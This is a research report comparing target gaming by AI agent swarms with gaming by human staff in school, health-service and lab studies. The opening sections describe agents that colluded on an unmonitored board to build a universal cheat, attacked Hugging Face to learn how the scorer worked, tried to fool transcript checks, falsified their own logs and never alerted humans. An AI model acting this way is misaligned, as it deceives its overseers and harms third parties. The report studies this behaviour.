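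ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit through the specified weakness. They included these targets unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a weakness is exploitable.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment. Reece (2026) quotes a passage from the report saying that the agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that the hardest tasks took up considerably more of the agents' discussions.

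The agents held those discussions on a message board they had improvised inside a shared software store. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

At first, most of the agents tried to solve their tasks as specified, though they had no permission to collaborate. But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had a universal cheat, a way to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

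The agents could have submitted their flags and passed. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also examine their transcripts, the records of what they had done, to check that they had used the specified weakness. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI never ran.

This suggests a limit to what a stricter checker can achieve. The agents avoided the simplest exploit because they believed the checker was stricter, but those with impossible tasks had no honest alternative, so they looked for a more elaborate exploit. The coffee roasters reacted similarly to better accounting by finding a way to influence the revaluation of their stock.

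### How a search for the scorer became an attack

The agents tried to substitute easier targets, tamper with their transcripts and interfere with the scoring. One agent with a large budget took over notes from the board's founder and began to organise this work. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled, nine had received work traceable to it. A group of peers with a shared record had thus developed something like a planner with workers, a structure that nobody had designed.

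The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started.

METR used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

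| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to learn about the scorer for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or learn about other runs for about 30%. The two motives overlap, because an agent could study another run either to copy its answer or to see how it had been scored. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which makes the second purpose more plausible.

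### Giving up a run for the group

Some experiments on the scorer could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. In some, an agent left behind a script to report on the scoring process after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, so the agent would never see the result. In others, an agent disabled its own target, hoping that an easier one would replace it.

The organisers often recruited agents that had little budget left or believed they had already failed. The agents called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag illegitimately, because they thought the scorer would find the evidence in its transcript. One recruiter told a poisoned agent that it had no score to lose and that the information could save hundreds.

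A short calculation shows why such a sacrifice reveals little about loyalty to the group. Let *p* be an agent's chance of passing if it protects its own run. Suppose that giving up the run would raise the chance of passing by Δ for each of *n* other agents, and that the agent values another's success at a fraction *w* of its own. It should then give up its run if

$$p < w\,n\,\Delta$$

With 300 other agents each gaining one percentage point, the right side is 3*w*. An agent with a 60% chance of passing would volunteer only if *w* were above 0.2. For an agent with a 1% chance, the threshold is about 0.003, so almost any concern for the others would be enough.

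The individual cases fit this reasoning fairly well. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, then decided that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Another promised to run an experiment, tried to delay it by two hours and apparently gave in when a third agent pressed it. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts prepared one for its own submission but deleted it minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

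### Individual scores and collective work

OpenAI scored each agent only on its own task, so a selfish agent could have used what it learned from the board and contributed nothing. METR noticed no free-riding of this kind, though agents preferred work that also helped with their own tasks. They freely shared discoveries that had no obvious use to themselves, and they rarely made explicit trades of help for help.

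The agents could have cooperated without thinking they had a team score. They all faced the same scorer, so a general way past it would have helped all of them. One agent's pass also took nothing from the others, unlike in DeepMind's race, where each problem could have only one winner. Agents with individual scores can therefore cooperate in gaming when the same exploit works for everyone.

Training may explain some of the help agents gave that did not improve their own scores. OpenAI says it lets agents delegate work and communicate in a fraction of its training and evaluation samples. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the company believes training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, an agent that accepted an assignment from the board was doing what had earned reward in training, and may not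 have considered the group's interests at all. METR did not investigate the training, so it cannot say how much training contributed.

### Refusals at OpenAI

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR describes one that called the activity malicious and declined to take part. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. These agents had some ethical limits, but they relied on each other to decide what those limits were.

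METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report and did not look for one.

Far more agents objected in DeepMind's swarm, but the two groups are not comparable samples. Anderson points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 1,200 on the board were a small and probably less scrupulous part of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. DeepMind's agents could come across the exploit while looking for honest proofs in a library the researchers had told them to use. They also lost points when others cheated, whereas the victims of OpenAI's swarm were outside it.

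| | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Credit for being first to prove a problem | A pass or fail on the agent's own task |
| Effect of one agent's success on the others | One fewer problem to claim | None |
| What the group pursued | Some agents claimed problems with false proofs, and others tried to stop them | A general way to make cheats pass |
| Communication between agents | Permitted and visible | Unauthorised and improvised |
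| A way to reach people | A complaints channel, unread during the run | None that the agents identified |

OpenAI also missed chances to discover its agents' messages. On 6 July, after heavy agent traffic caused an outage, the company replaced the software store, which erased an earlier board. Anderson says OpenAI hadn't detected that board when it did this. By 8 July, agents had started a new one. Anderson also says OpenAI had deliberately disabled monitoring systems for these evaluations.

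Paglieri and colleagues argue, in a passage quoted by The Indian Express, that depriving agents of legitimate channels encourages them to set up unmonitored ones. The OpenAI case is consistent with this, but DeepMind's open channels also carried the exploit and did not prevent any of the false claims. The channels made the cheating visible, which would have helped only if somebody had been watching and able to act.

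### What the records can support

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. To test how complete the transcripts were, the investigators took 100 random messages and searched for the agents that wrote them. For 93 messages they found the exact action that produced the message, and for six more they found a likely author. The transcripts therefore cover most of the communication, although many are missing small parts.

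At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain falsified results. The agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another, and they used it to alter parts of their own records. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The investigators cannot rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to detect. The agents showed little interest in altering their recorded reasoning, so that reasoning is useful but not conclusive evidence of motive.

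The investigators also relied on AI for the analysis, because most transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days. They delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the swarm. These analysts missed data, reported differences that did not exist, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but is not confident that it would have noticed. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

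These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message total comes mainly from counting entries with fixed rules, so it depends little on the analysts' judgement. The estimate of 700 attackers relies on an AI classifier. So do the motives in the table, which METR did not have time to inspect in detail. The findings that no agent free-rode or reported to humans are even less certain, because the search could have missed a rare case. An analyst that sympathised with the agents might also have described their cooperation as nobler than it was.

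Neither case shows how much the group itself increased gaming, because neither account includes a comparison with similar agents working alone. OpenAI may have the data for one, since its ExploitGym runs probably included many agents that had impossible tasks but never found the message board. METR's collection leaves these agents out because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the attack. Comparing agents that never found the board with agents that used it and had the same tasks would help separate the effect of the board from the effect of an impossible task, if researchers could account for the greater likelihood that agents already inclined to cheat would find the board.

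## How human staff respond to targets

Researchers have better comparative evidence on how people respond to targets than on how the two swarms do. They have given volunteers different targets in the laboratory, compared neighbouring health services with and without published ratings, and searched years of school tests for altered answers.

### Lying about a narrow miss

In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma gave 154 students seven letters at a time and one minute to make words from them. After seven rounds, the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made at least nine valid words. Nine words was hard to reach because it was the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study.

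The researchers told one group of students to do their best. A second group had a target of nine words a round, and a third had the same target plus $2 for each round in which they reached it. Students in the third group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. Everyone put their word lists and their claims into separate sealed boxes, so they had reason to think nobody could compare the two. The researchers could match them because each student had different letters in an extra round.

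| | Do your best | Target | Target with pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds with nine or more words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who made at least one false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims after exactly eight words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Students with a paid target reached nine words about twice as often as those told to do their best, and nearly three times as many made a false claim. The groups' difference in average word count was too small to rule out chance. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute the small difference to the one-minute limit, since goals work partly by making people persist longer.

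Some of the false claims were probably honest mistakes, especially after eight words, when a single invalid word could mislead a student. But students asked only to do their best had no reason to exaggerate, so their rate of 4 in 27 is a rough estimate of how often such mistakes happen. Both target groups were well above it. The evidence is weaker for the unpaid target than for the paid one. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looked only for an increase in false claims. In a two-sided test, the effect of the unpaid target would not be significant at the usual level.

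Students who lied about some misses and admitted others had averaged 7.46 words in the rounds they misreported and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly, so they tended to lie when they were closer to the target. On the invented support desk, by contrast, an agent further from its target needs more sham closures, so a higher target means more gaming. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted the students' behavior because a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is harder to admit, but their experiment can't separate the two reasons. If the same pattern holds at work, a target just out of reach may produce more false reports than a hopeless one, although employees who fear dismissal might behave differently.

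The students also limited their dishonesty when taking the money. Any of them could have emptied the envelope, but only one took more than they had claimed to earn, and only by one dollar.

### Ambulances that arrived within eight minutes

In 2001, the British government began publishing "star ratings" for trusts, the local organisations that run hospitals and ambulances in England's National Health Service. Each trust received a single score based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers of trusts with poor ratings faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

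One target was for ambulance trusts to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. After the government made it a key target for the ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust managed nearly 70%.

Some of that improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. In unaltered records, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that staff had reclassified calls that took between eight and nine minutes. As with the students, the falsified times were concentrated among near misses.

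A cluster at the limit doesn't prove falsification by itself, because people also hurry when they are about to miss a deadline. Hospital emergency departments had a four-hour target, and the number of patients leaving also peaked at four hours, though less sharply. Staff may have treated some of those patients faster to meet the target. The corrected times that inspectors found are therefore better evidence of dishonesty than the shape of the graph.

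The emergency departments did improve, but probably by less than they reported. Officially, the share of patients who stayed no longer than four hours rose from 77% in 2002 to 94.7% in the spring of 2004. When inspectors surveyed patients, 69% said in 2002–03 that they had spent less than four hours there, and 77% said so in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember, but both sources show waits getting shorter. Bevan and Hood also cite reports that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the measurement period, and that some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could treat them within four hours.

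The worst recorded harm occurred at a major hospital that reported its figures accurately. It met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that this was probably an underestimate.

The best evidence for the targets comes from the rest of the United Kingdom, which had the same kind of health service but no star ratings. At the end of March 2003, virtually no patients in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Some English trusts falsified their waiting lists, but auditors who visited 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at only three. Unless the auditors missed a great deal, falsification can't explain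 most of the gap. Other policy differences between the four countries might explain some of it.

The health-policy writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by Bevan's university, LSE, has no doubt that the approach worked. Bevan and Hood are less sure. They accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but because nobody audited the data systematically, they can't tell how much of the improvement was real or how much areas without targets suffered.

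Targets can also hold back people who could do better. Soviet planners based each factory's next target on its last results, so a manager who far exceeded the plan would face a harder one the following year. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's advice that a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". Such a manager stops just past the target, as a satisficer would, but does so to keep the next target low.

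### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools. They had every pupil's answer to every question on the annual reading and mathematics tests from 1993 to 2000. They reasoned that cheating would leave two kinds of evidence.

The first is a large gain in test scores that disappears a year later, because the pupils had not learned anything extra. Jacob and Levitt measured this with

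$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1 - g_{t+1})^2$$

where *g*<sub>t</sub> is the class's rank for improvement this year, from 0 to 1, and *g*<sub>t+1</sub> is the rank of the same pupils' improvement next year. A class in the middle both times scores 0.5. If a talented teacher brings a class to 0.95 and it makes average progress the next year, it scores about 1.15. A class that goes from 0.95 to 0.05 scores about 1.8.

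The second kind of evidence is in the pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of correct answers for many pupils. Jacob and Levitt looked for improbable blocks of identical answers. They also looked for classes whose pupils' answers matched too often or matched on only certain questions, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and unusual score swings can each appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt looked at how often they appeared together. Across most of the range, classes with more suspicious answers were only slightly more likely to have unusual score swings, but the proportion rose steeply among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the gentle trend to estimate how often honest classes at that extreme would have such swings, and attributed the excess to cheating. Depending on the cutoffs,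 they estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests each year, which they summarise as at least 4% to 5%.

The true rate of cheating is probably higher, because the researchers' method misses many cases. When they changed three consecutive answers on real answer sheets for a quarter of the class, it detected only 4% of cases. When they changed six answers for half the class, it detected more than half. In a simulation of an excellent teacher who achieved the same gain honestly, it raised a false alarm only 2% of the time.

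In 2002 the school system let them test the method on more than 100 classrooms. Pupils sat a second test a few weeks after the first, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives the average reading gain since the previous year, except for the random sample, where the figure combines reading and mathematics.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
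| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random | 14.5 | 12.2 |

In the second set of results, the classrooms suspected of cheating lost more than half their gain, while those with apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. Jacob and Levitt had sorted the classrooms before they saw these results, so the findings are unusually strong support for a statistical method of detecting gaming.

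Cheating also increased when more depended on the tests. From 1996, a school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and pupils in certain years soon had to pass reading and mathematics to move up. In classes one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly 0.4 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by roughly 0.7, compared with an overall cheating rate of 1.1%. Classes equally far above average showed no significant change. This fits the argument that a single cutoff mainly encourages cheating among people who would struggle to reach it honestly.

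Neither policy gave teachers a bonus or a target of their own. The probation threshold applied to the whole school, so a teacher who cheated took a personal risk for a benefit that all the staff shared. The simple theory of free-riding predicts that few teachers would do this. However, cheating in one classroom was more likely when there was cheating in other classrooms at the same school, so a principal or test coordinator may have organised some of it.

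### Sales quotas at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, gave branch employees individual sales goals, and some employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for to meet them. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined the bank $100 million, part of $185 million in total penalties. The Bureau's order cited the bank's estimate that employees might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted 565,000 credit-card applications without permission. A later review of a longer period raised the estimate to about 3.5 million accounts. The bank said it had dismissed about 5,300 employees.

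An unwanted account is much like a sham ticket closure. The totals count suspicious accounts, some of which customers may have agreed to. They show how large this kind of gaming can become when thousands of people face the same quota, but not how much of it the quotas caused, because there is no comparison with similar branches that had no quotas.

### Shared pay and shared lies

Several studies have found that people work more and cheat more when they share the proceeds of their work, although they should do less of both if they cared only about their own pay.

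In *Team incentives and worker heterogeneity*, Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan studied a garment factory that moved over three years from paying each worker by the piece to paying teams for their joint output. Productivity rose by 14% on average. The earliest teams improved most, and the benefit shrank as more workers joined teams. The most productive workers tended to join first, although many of them earned less by doing so, so they must have valued something about teamwork besides the pay. The factory also reorganised the work when it introduced teams, so the 14% rise can't be attributed entirely to shared pay.

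A laboratory experiment by Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2025), *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, comes closer to isolating the effect of pay. People worked independently on tasks where each person's contribution was identifiable, and were paid through equal sharing, individual piece rates or a winner-take-all contest. Teams produced most under equal sharing. The gain came from the less able workers, who Freeman and colleagues suggest felt guilty about letting their teammates down. Participants still preferred piece rates, though equal sharing became more popular when the team had to reach a threshold.

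In *Lying and Team Incentives* (2013), Conrads and colleagues asked people to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Some kept the payment for their own roll, while others pooled it with a partner and split the total. People in pairs lied more, even though they gained only half as much from their own lie.

In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Weisel and Shalvi had two players take turns rolling a die. The first rolled in private and reported a number. The second saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, both players received that amount, and otherwise they got nothing. Honest players would match about one time in six, but pairs reported a match in roughly four rounds out of five. They lied less when the experimenters reduced or removed one player's reason to lie. Each player received the full value of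 a match rather than a share of it, much as a designer can give every agent in a team the full team score.

Both dice games involved small sums, and only the experimenters lost money, so the results may overstate how readily colleagues would lie to an employer or a customer.

### Why sharing can raise both work and lying

Concern for teammates explains part of these results. Suppose *n* people split their gains equally, and each values a teammate's gain at a fraction *w* of their own. One more unit for the team is then worth

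$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,w}{n}$$

to the person who produces it. For a pair with no concern for each other this is 0.5, and with *w* = 0.5 it is 0.75. It reaches 1, its value under individual pay, only when people care about their teammates as much as about themselves. Concern of this kind can therefore offset free-riding, but it can't explain why people sometimes work harder or lie more than they do for themselves alone.

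For sharing to increase work or lying, it must also change how unpleasant they are. Suppose someone who lies alone chooses a level of 1, and the discomfort of lying rises with the square of that level. In a pair with *w* = 0.5, the same person will lie more than they did alone if sharing the gain reduces the discomfort at each level by more than a quarter. This seems plausible, because a lie that helps someone else is easier to excuse. Conrads and colleagues suggest that people in a team also feel less responsible for the outcome.

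Guilt discourages slacking under team pay, because someone who slacks off reduces their teammates' pay as well as their own. Team members can also help and teach each other, which raises output without anybody working harder. Hamilton and colleagues attribute part of the factory's improvement to collaborative skills that had been worth little under individual pay.

Loyalty to a team can therefore produce either result. The factory's workers probably had few ways to inflate their output, because anyone can count finished garments. In the dice games, players could help a partner only by reporting a false number.

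### When targets improve the work

Most research on goals is more encouraging than these cases. In 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies, most of them on the benefits of specific, challenging goals. People given such goals performed better than people told to do their best, on tasks from solving anagrams to sewing and drilling. In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accept that hundreds of studies support this, but argue that managers prescribe goals too freely and overlook the side effects. They continued the dispute in a follow-up, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009).

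The two sides mostly studied different things. Researchers who measure only performance will not find dishonesty, and an experiment with one-minute rounds leaves little time for extra persistence to improve performance. Whether a target does more good than harm also depends on the job.

One condition for a target to work well is that the measure covers most of what matters. A count of stitched garments leaves out less of what matters than the waiting time for new patients. Goals also seem to help less with some complex tasks, perhaps because they discourage people from experimenting. Schweitzer and colleagues report that challenging goals in negotiations have improved what individuals got for themselves but reduced the two sides' joint profit.

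It also helps if someone other than the person under pressure controls the evidence. The students marked their own work, and the trusts themselves supplied much of the data behind the star ratings. In Chicago, teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat than those who swapped classes. Cheating was 65% less likely in classrooms that combined year groups, where a teacher would have had to alter two different tests. Jacob and Levitt think proper safeguards could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost, but not the many other ways of gaming a test, such as suspending disruptive pupils during the test period.

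People also need the ability to reach the goal and some commitment to it. Commitment may carry a risk, since *Motivated to disengage* links it to moral disengagement, in which people convince themselves that their usual moral standards don't apply. In the word experiment, however, more committed students made more words, and those who lied were no more committed than those who didn't.

Removing payment for meeting targets does not reliably prevent cheating. Schweitzer and colleagues expected paid targets to produce more false claims than unpaid ones, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, and teachers in Chicago cheated with no bonus at stake.

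Most people in these studies did not cheat, even under pressure. About 70% of the students with a paid target never made a false claim. In the health-service studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their targets. Bevan and Hood worry that such proportions grow over time, because honest managers see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game as well. They had only scattered hospital inspections, too few to measure how many managers changed their behaviour. Five of DeepMind's mathematical agents went through a similar change within half an hour.

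## AI agents and people under the same pressure

Rates of cheating can't be compared between students making words from letters and AI agents trading coffee, because the tasks are too different. A few recent studies allow a closer comparison, either by giving people and language models the same decisions or by putting models under a kind of pressure that researchers had already tested on people. Most of these studies measure whether a person or model breaks a stated rule, which is related to gaming a score but not the same.

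### Choosing interview questions

Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, gave 18 models and a group of human-resources professionals a list of 200 job-interview questions and asked them to choose 25. Under US federal law, 50 of the questions are unlawful for an employer to ask, such as "Are you pregnant?". The measure is the illegal selection rate:

$$\text{ISR} = \frac{\text{unlawful questions chosen}}{\text{all questions chosen}}$$

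Someone who chose at random would score 25% on average. In the low-pressure version, participants saw a job title and a list of duties. In the high-pressure version, they also read a company policy memo that required interviewers to assess candidates in areas such as health and religious observance. Some participants also got a compliance instruction that named the relevant laws. The table gives the average rate for the professionals, with the number of people in brackets.

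| Professionals included | Duties only | Policy memo | Memo and compliance instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who passed both attention checks | 1.20% (41) | 11.63% (36) | 1.89% (36) |
| Everyone | 5.10% (73) | 12.03% (76) | 6.77% (74) |

Nghiem and colleagues use the first row for their main comparison. Under the memo, those people chose about three unlawful questions out of 25. Nine of the 18 models had a higher rate, and six exceeded 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 0% to 63.4%, far above chance, so it must have been picking out unlawful questions to satisfy the memo. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero.

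The compliance instruction helped the models as well as the people. It lowered the median model's rate under the policy memo by 10.59 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average across four kinds of pressure memo fell from 36.9% to 1.2%. Quoting the laws at length added little, which suggests that the models already had this information but had not applied it.

About half the professionals failed at least one attention check, and excluding them makes the effects larger. Among those who passed every check, the memo raised the violation rate almost tenfold, and the compliance instruction nearly eliminated violations. With everyone included, the memo roughly doubled the rate and the instruction halved it. The rate under the memo alone is almost the same either way, so the comparison with the models doesn't depend on the exclusion.

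The count of nine models is slightly less certain because it includes Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model's rate was 14.5%, but nearly all its unlawful choices came from answers that did not contain exactly 25 questions. Without those answers, its rate under the memo would be below 1%. Gemini's result is more robust. Nghiem and colleagues suppressed its reasoning in the main runs, and when they allowed it to reason, its rate rose to between 71% and 80%.

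### Bending a company rule

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) examines conflicts between a company's rules and its goals. In one scenario, a software company has a rule against building custom features, but a large client will leave unless it gets one. Respondents could follow the rule, break it or refer the decision to a superior. Each of the 200 basic scenarios had five further versions, each adding a different pressure. Seven crowdworkers with work experience judged every version, including the basic ones, for a total of 8,400 human decisions.

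Without added pressure, people followed the rule in 71.8% of cases and broke it in 10.9%. Under pressure, they followed it in only 42% to 52% of cases. They broke it most often when doing so seemed acceptable to a superior or within the company's culture (33.4% of cases). They broke it in 20.1% of cases when doing so would bring them a bonus or promotion.

The models reacted differently to personal gain. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss broke the rule in only 0.6% to 4.0% of those cases. Every type of pressure also led GPT-5 to refer more decisions upward, raising the share from 31.3% to between 54% and 72%.

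GPT-5 could hardly have broken the rule less often under pressure, though. Without pressure, it followed the rule in at least 65% of cases and referred another 31.3%, so it broke the rule in at most 3.7%. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 are better evidence of a real fall in rule-breaking. They broke the rule in roughly 70% of cases without pressure, and did so less often when breaking it would benefit them.

Breaking a rule in this study isn't necessarily a failure, because Kawarada and colleagues deliberately wrote imperfect rules, and the seven people who judged each case agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. The bonus was also imaginary for everyone, and people might break more rules for real money. If so, the study understates the gap between people and models.

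### Pressure on an auditor

In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026), each model played an auditor at a fictional manufacturer. The model estimated how much the company should set aside for items such as unpaid customer debts. It then received a message, with no new evidence, saying that a named person thought the estimate was too high or too low. Some messages also hinted that the auditor was in line for promotion or that the client might offer the auditor a job.

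Wang ran twelve settings, each one model at one level of reasoning, and compared the results with earlier experiments on human auditors.

| Source of pressure | AI agents | Earlier work on people |
|---|---|---|
| The partner in charge | Every setting revised some estimates, but GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 almost only towards caution | Auditors yielded to the superior's wish to approve the accounts |
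| A colleague of equal rank | Eleven settings revised some estimates | Peers made no significant difference |
| The client's finance chief | GPT-6 models, Opus and Sonnet never moved towards the client's figure | Auditors yielded to the client, within limits |
| A hint of promotion or a job | Agents revised their estimates less | Professional rules assume that auditors would yield more |

Wang concludes that models responded in the opposite way from people to pressure from clients, colleagues and career hints, but not to pressure from the partner. However, no people took this test, and the three contrasts differ in strength. The earlier peer experiments conveyed what colleagues considered normal, whereas the colleague in Wang's test asked outright for a revision. The claim about how people respond to career hints is mainly an assumption, and one recent study found that career concerns made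 auditors more cautious about important clients. The contrast over client pressure is the most convincing, although Claude Haiku and the Qwen settings sometimes moved towards the client's position.

The career hints also praised the auditor, and praise on its own seems to have made some models yield less. The hints' effect on reporting is clearer. The share of cases that agents escalated was 41 percentage points higher with a hint than with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

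### When a small fine makes things worse

Okamoto and colleagues tested purchasing agents that could save $2,400 by ignoring an environmental rule. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When the instructions also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it obeyed 100% of the time.

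Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began fining them for it. The usual explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a price. The models may have behaved like the parents for a different reason. An agent that knows nothing about the penalty may assume it is severe, so learning that it is small and unlikely would lower the penalty it expects for breaking the rule. Five of the twelve models obeyed the mandatory rule every time, with or without the small fine.

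Deadlines had a more uniform effect. When the rule was worded as information, the fine was small, and the user cited a deadline, no model followed the rule more than 9% of the time. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether a hurried employee would have followed it more often.

### Why the results point in different directions

In HireWatch, several models broke the law more often than people did, but in GAIN, leading models broke fewer company rules than people did. Both results could occur if the models do whatever written company policy requires. They would then ask unlawful questions when a policy requires them and refuse to make exceptions when a policy forbids them.

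There is some evidence that AI agents give more weight to company policy than to individual managers. In HireWatch, the policy memo had more effect than a senior manager's memo. In the purchasing study, a board policy on costs undermined the environmental rule more reliably than a manager's permission did. But deference to company policy is far from universal, since Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 broke most of the company rules in GAIN without any pressure. The studies also used mostly different models.

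A personal bonus is a different kind of pressure because it is a familiar sign of a conflict of interest. In Wang's experiment, almost every reply from OpenAI and Anthropic models described the client's job hint as a threat to the model's independence, as the audit profession's code does. Replies described the promotion hint this way much less often, and Opus's never did. The models may have been reacting more to a textbook warning sign than to the prospect of gain.

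The options available to the agents also mattered. GAIN and the audit experiment let agents refer a decision upward, while HireWatch let them respond only with question numbers. In a smaller HireWatch test, four models wrote their own questions. Sonnet 4.6 refused 73% of the time under the policy memo. The other three never refused, and between 6% and 11% of their questions were unlawful.

None of these four studies tests metric gaming itself, because none gives participants a score to inflate. HireWatch, the purchasing study and GAIN test whether someone breaks a rule under pressure, though in GAIN breaking the rule may serve the company's real goals. The audit experiment tests whether a judgement changes without evidence.

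*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing AI agents and people under the same pressure. In the study, people instructed machine agents on tasks with an incentive to cheat. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), people requested more dishonesty when they could set a general goal or supply training examples than when they had to specify each action. Machine agents were also much more willing than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions.

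That second result suggests that managers lose a safeguard when they replace staff with AI agents, because some employees would have refused an instruction to cheat. It doesn't show whether AI agents or people would game a target more without being asked, since following such an instruction is different from finding a way to cheat while pursuing an ordinary goal.

### How AI agents differ from staff

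Agents and people may make the same choice for different reasons and with different consequences for a company. Researchers have tested some of these differences but only argued for others.

AI agents have no wage or career. GAIN and the audit experiment partly test how this affects their behavior, and both found that promises of personal gain did not sway leading models. But these promises were only text in a prompt, and the models may have been describing how a good employee would behave. The coffee agents, which faced replacement if they missed a target, show that pressure can still affect agents without a salary.

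Training may influence AI agents in the way that incentives such as pay influence people. Experiments have tested part of this claim. Hu and colleagues produced gaming by rewarding it, and Thaman found more gaming in a model trained with more reinforcement learning. The analogy is imperfect because an employer can cancel a bonus, but a habit learned in training may remain after the reward is removed. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that training gives models competing drives to obey the law and to help the user, but they did not test this. Developers' descriptions of their training did not predict which models complied.

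Identical copies may err together. Suppose each of *n* agents games a measure with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The standard deviation of the share that games is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}{n}}$$

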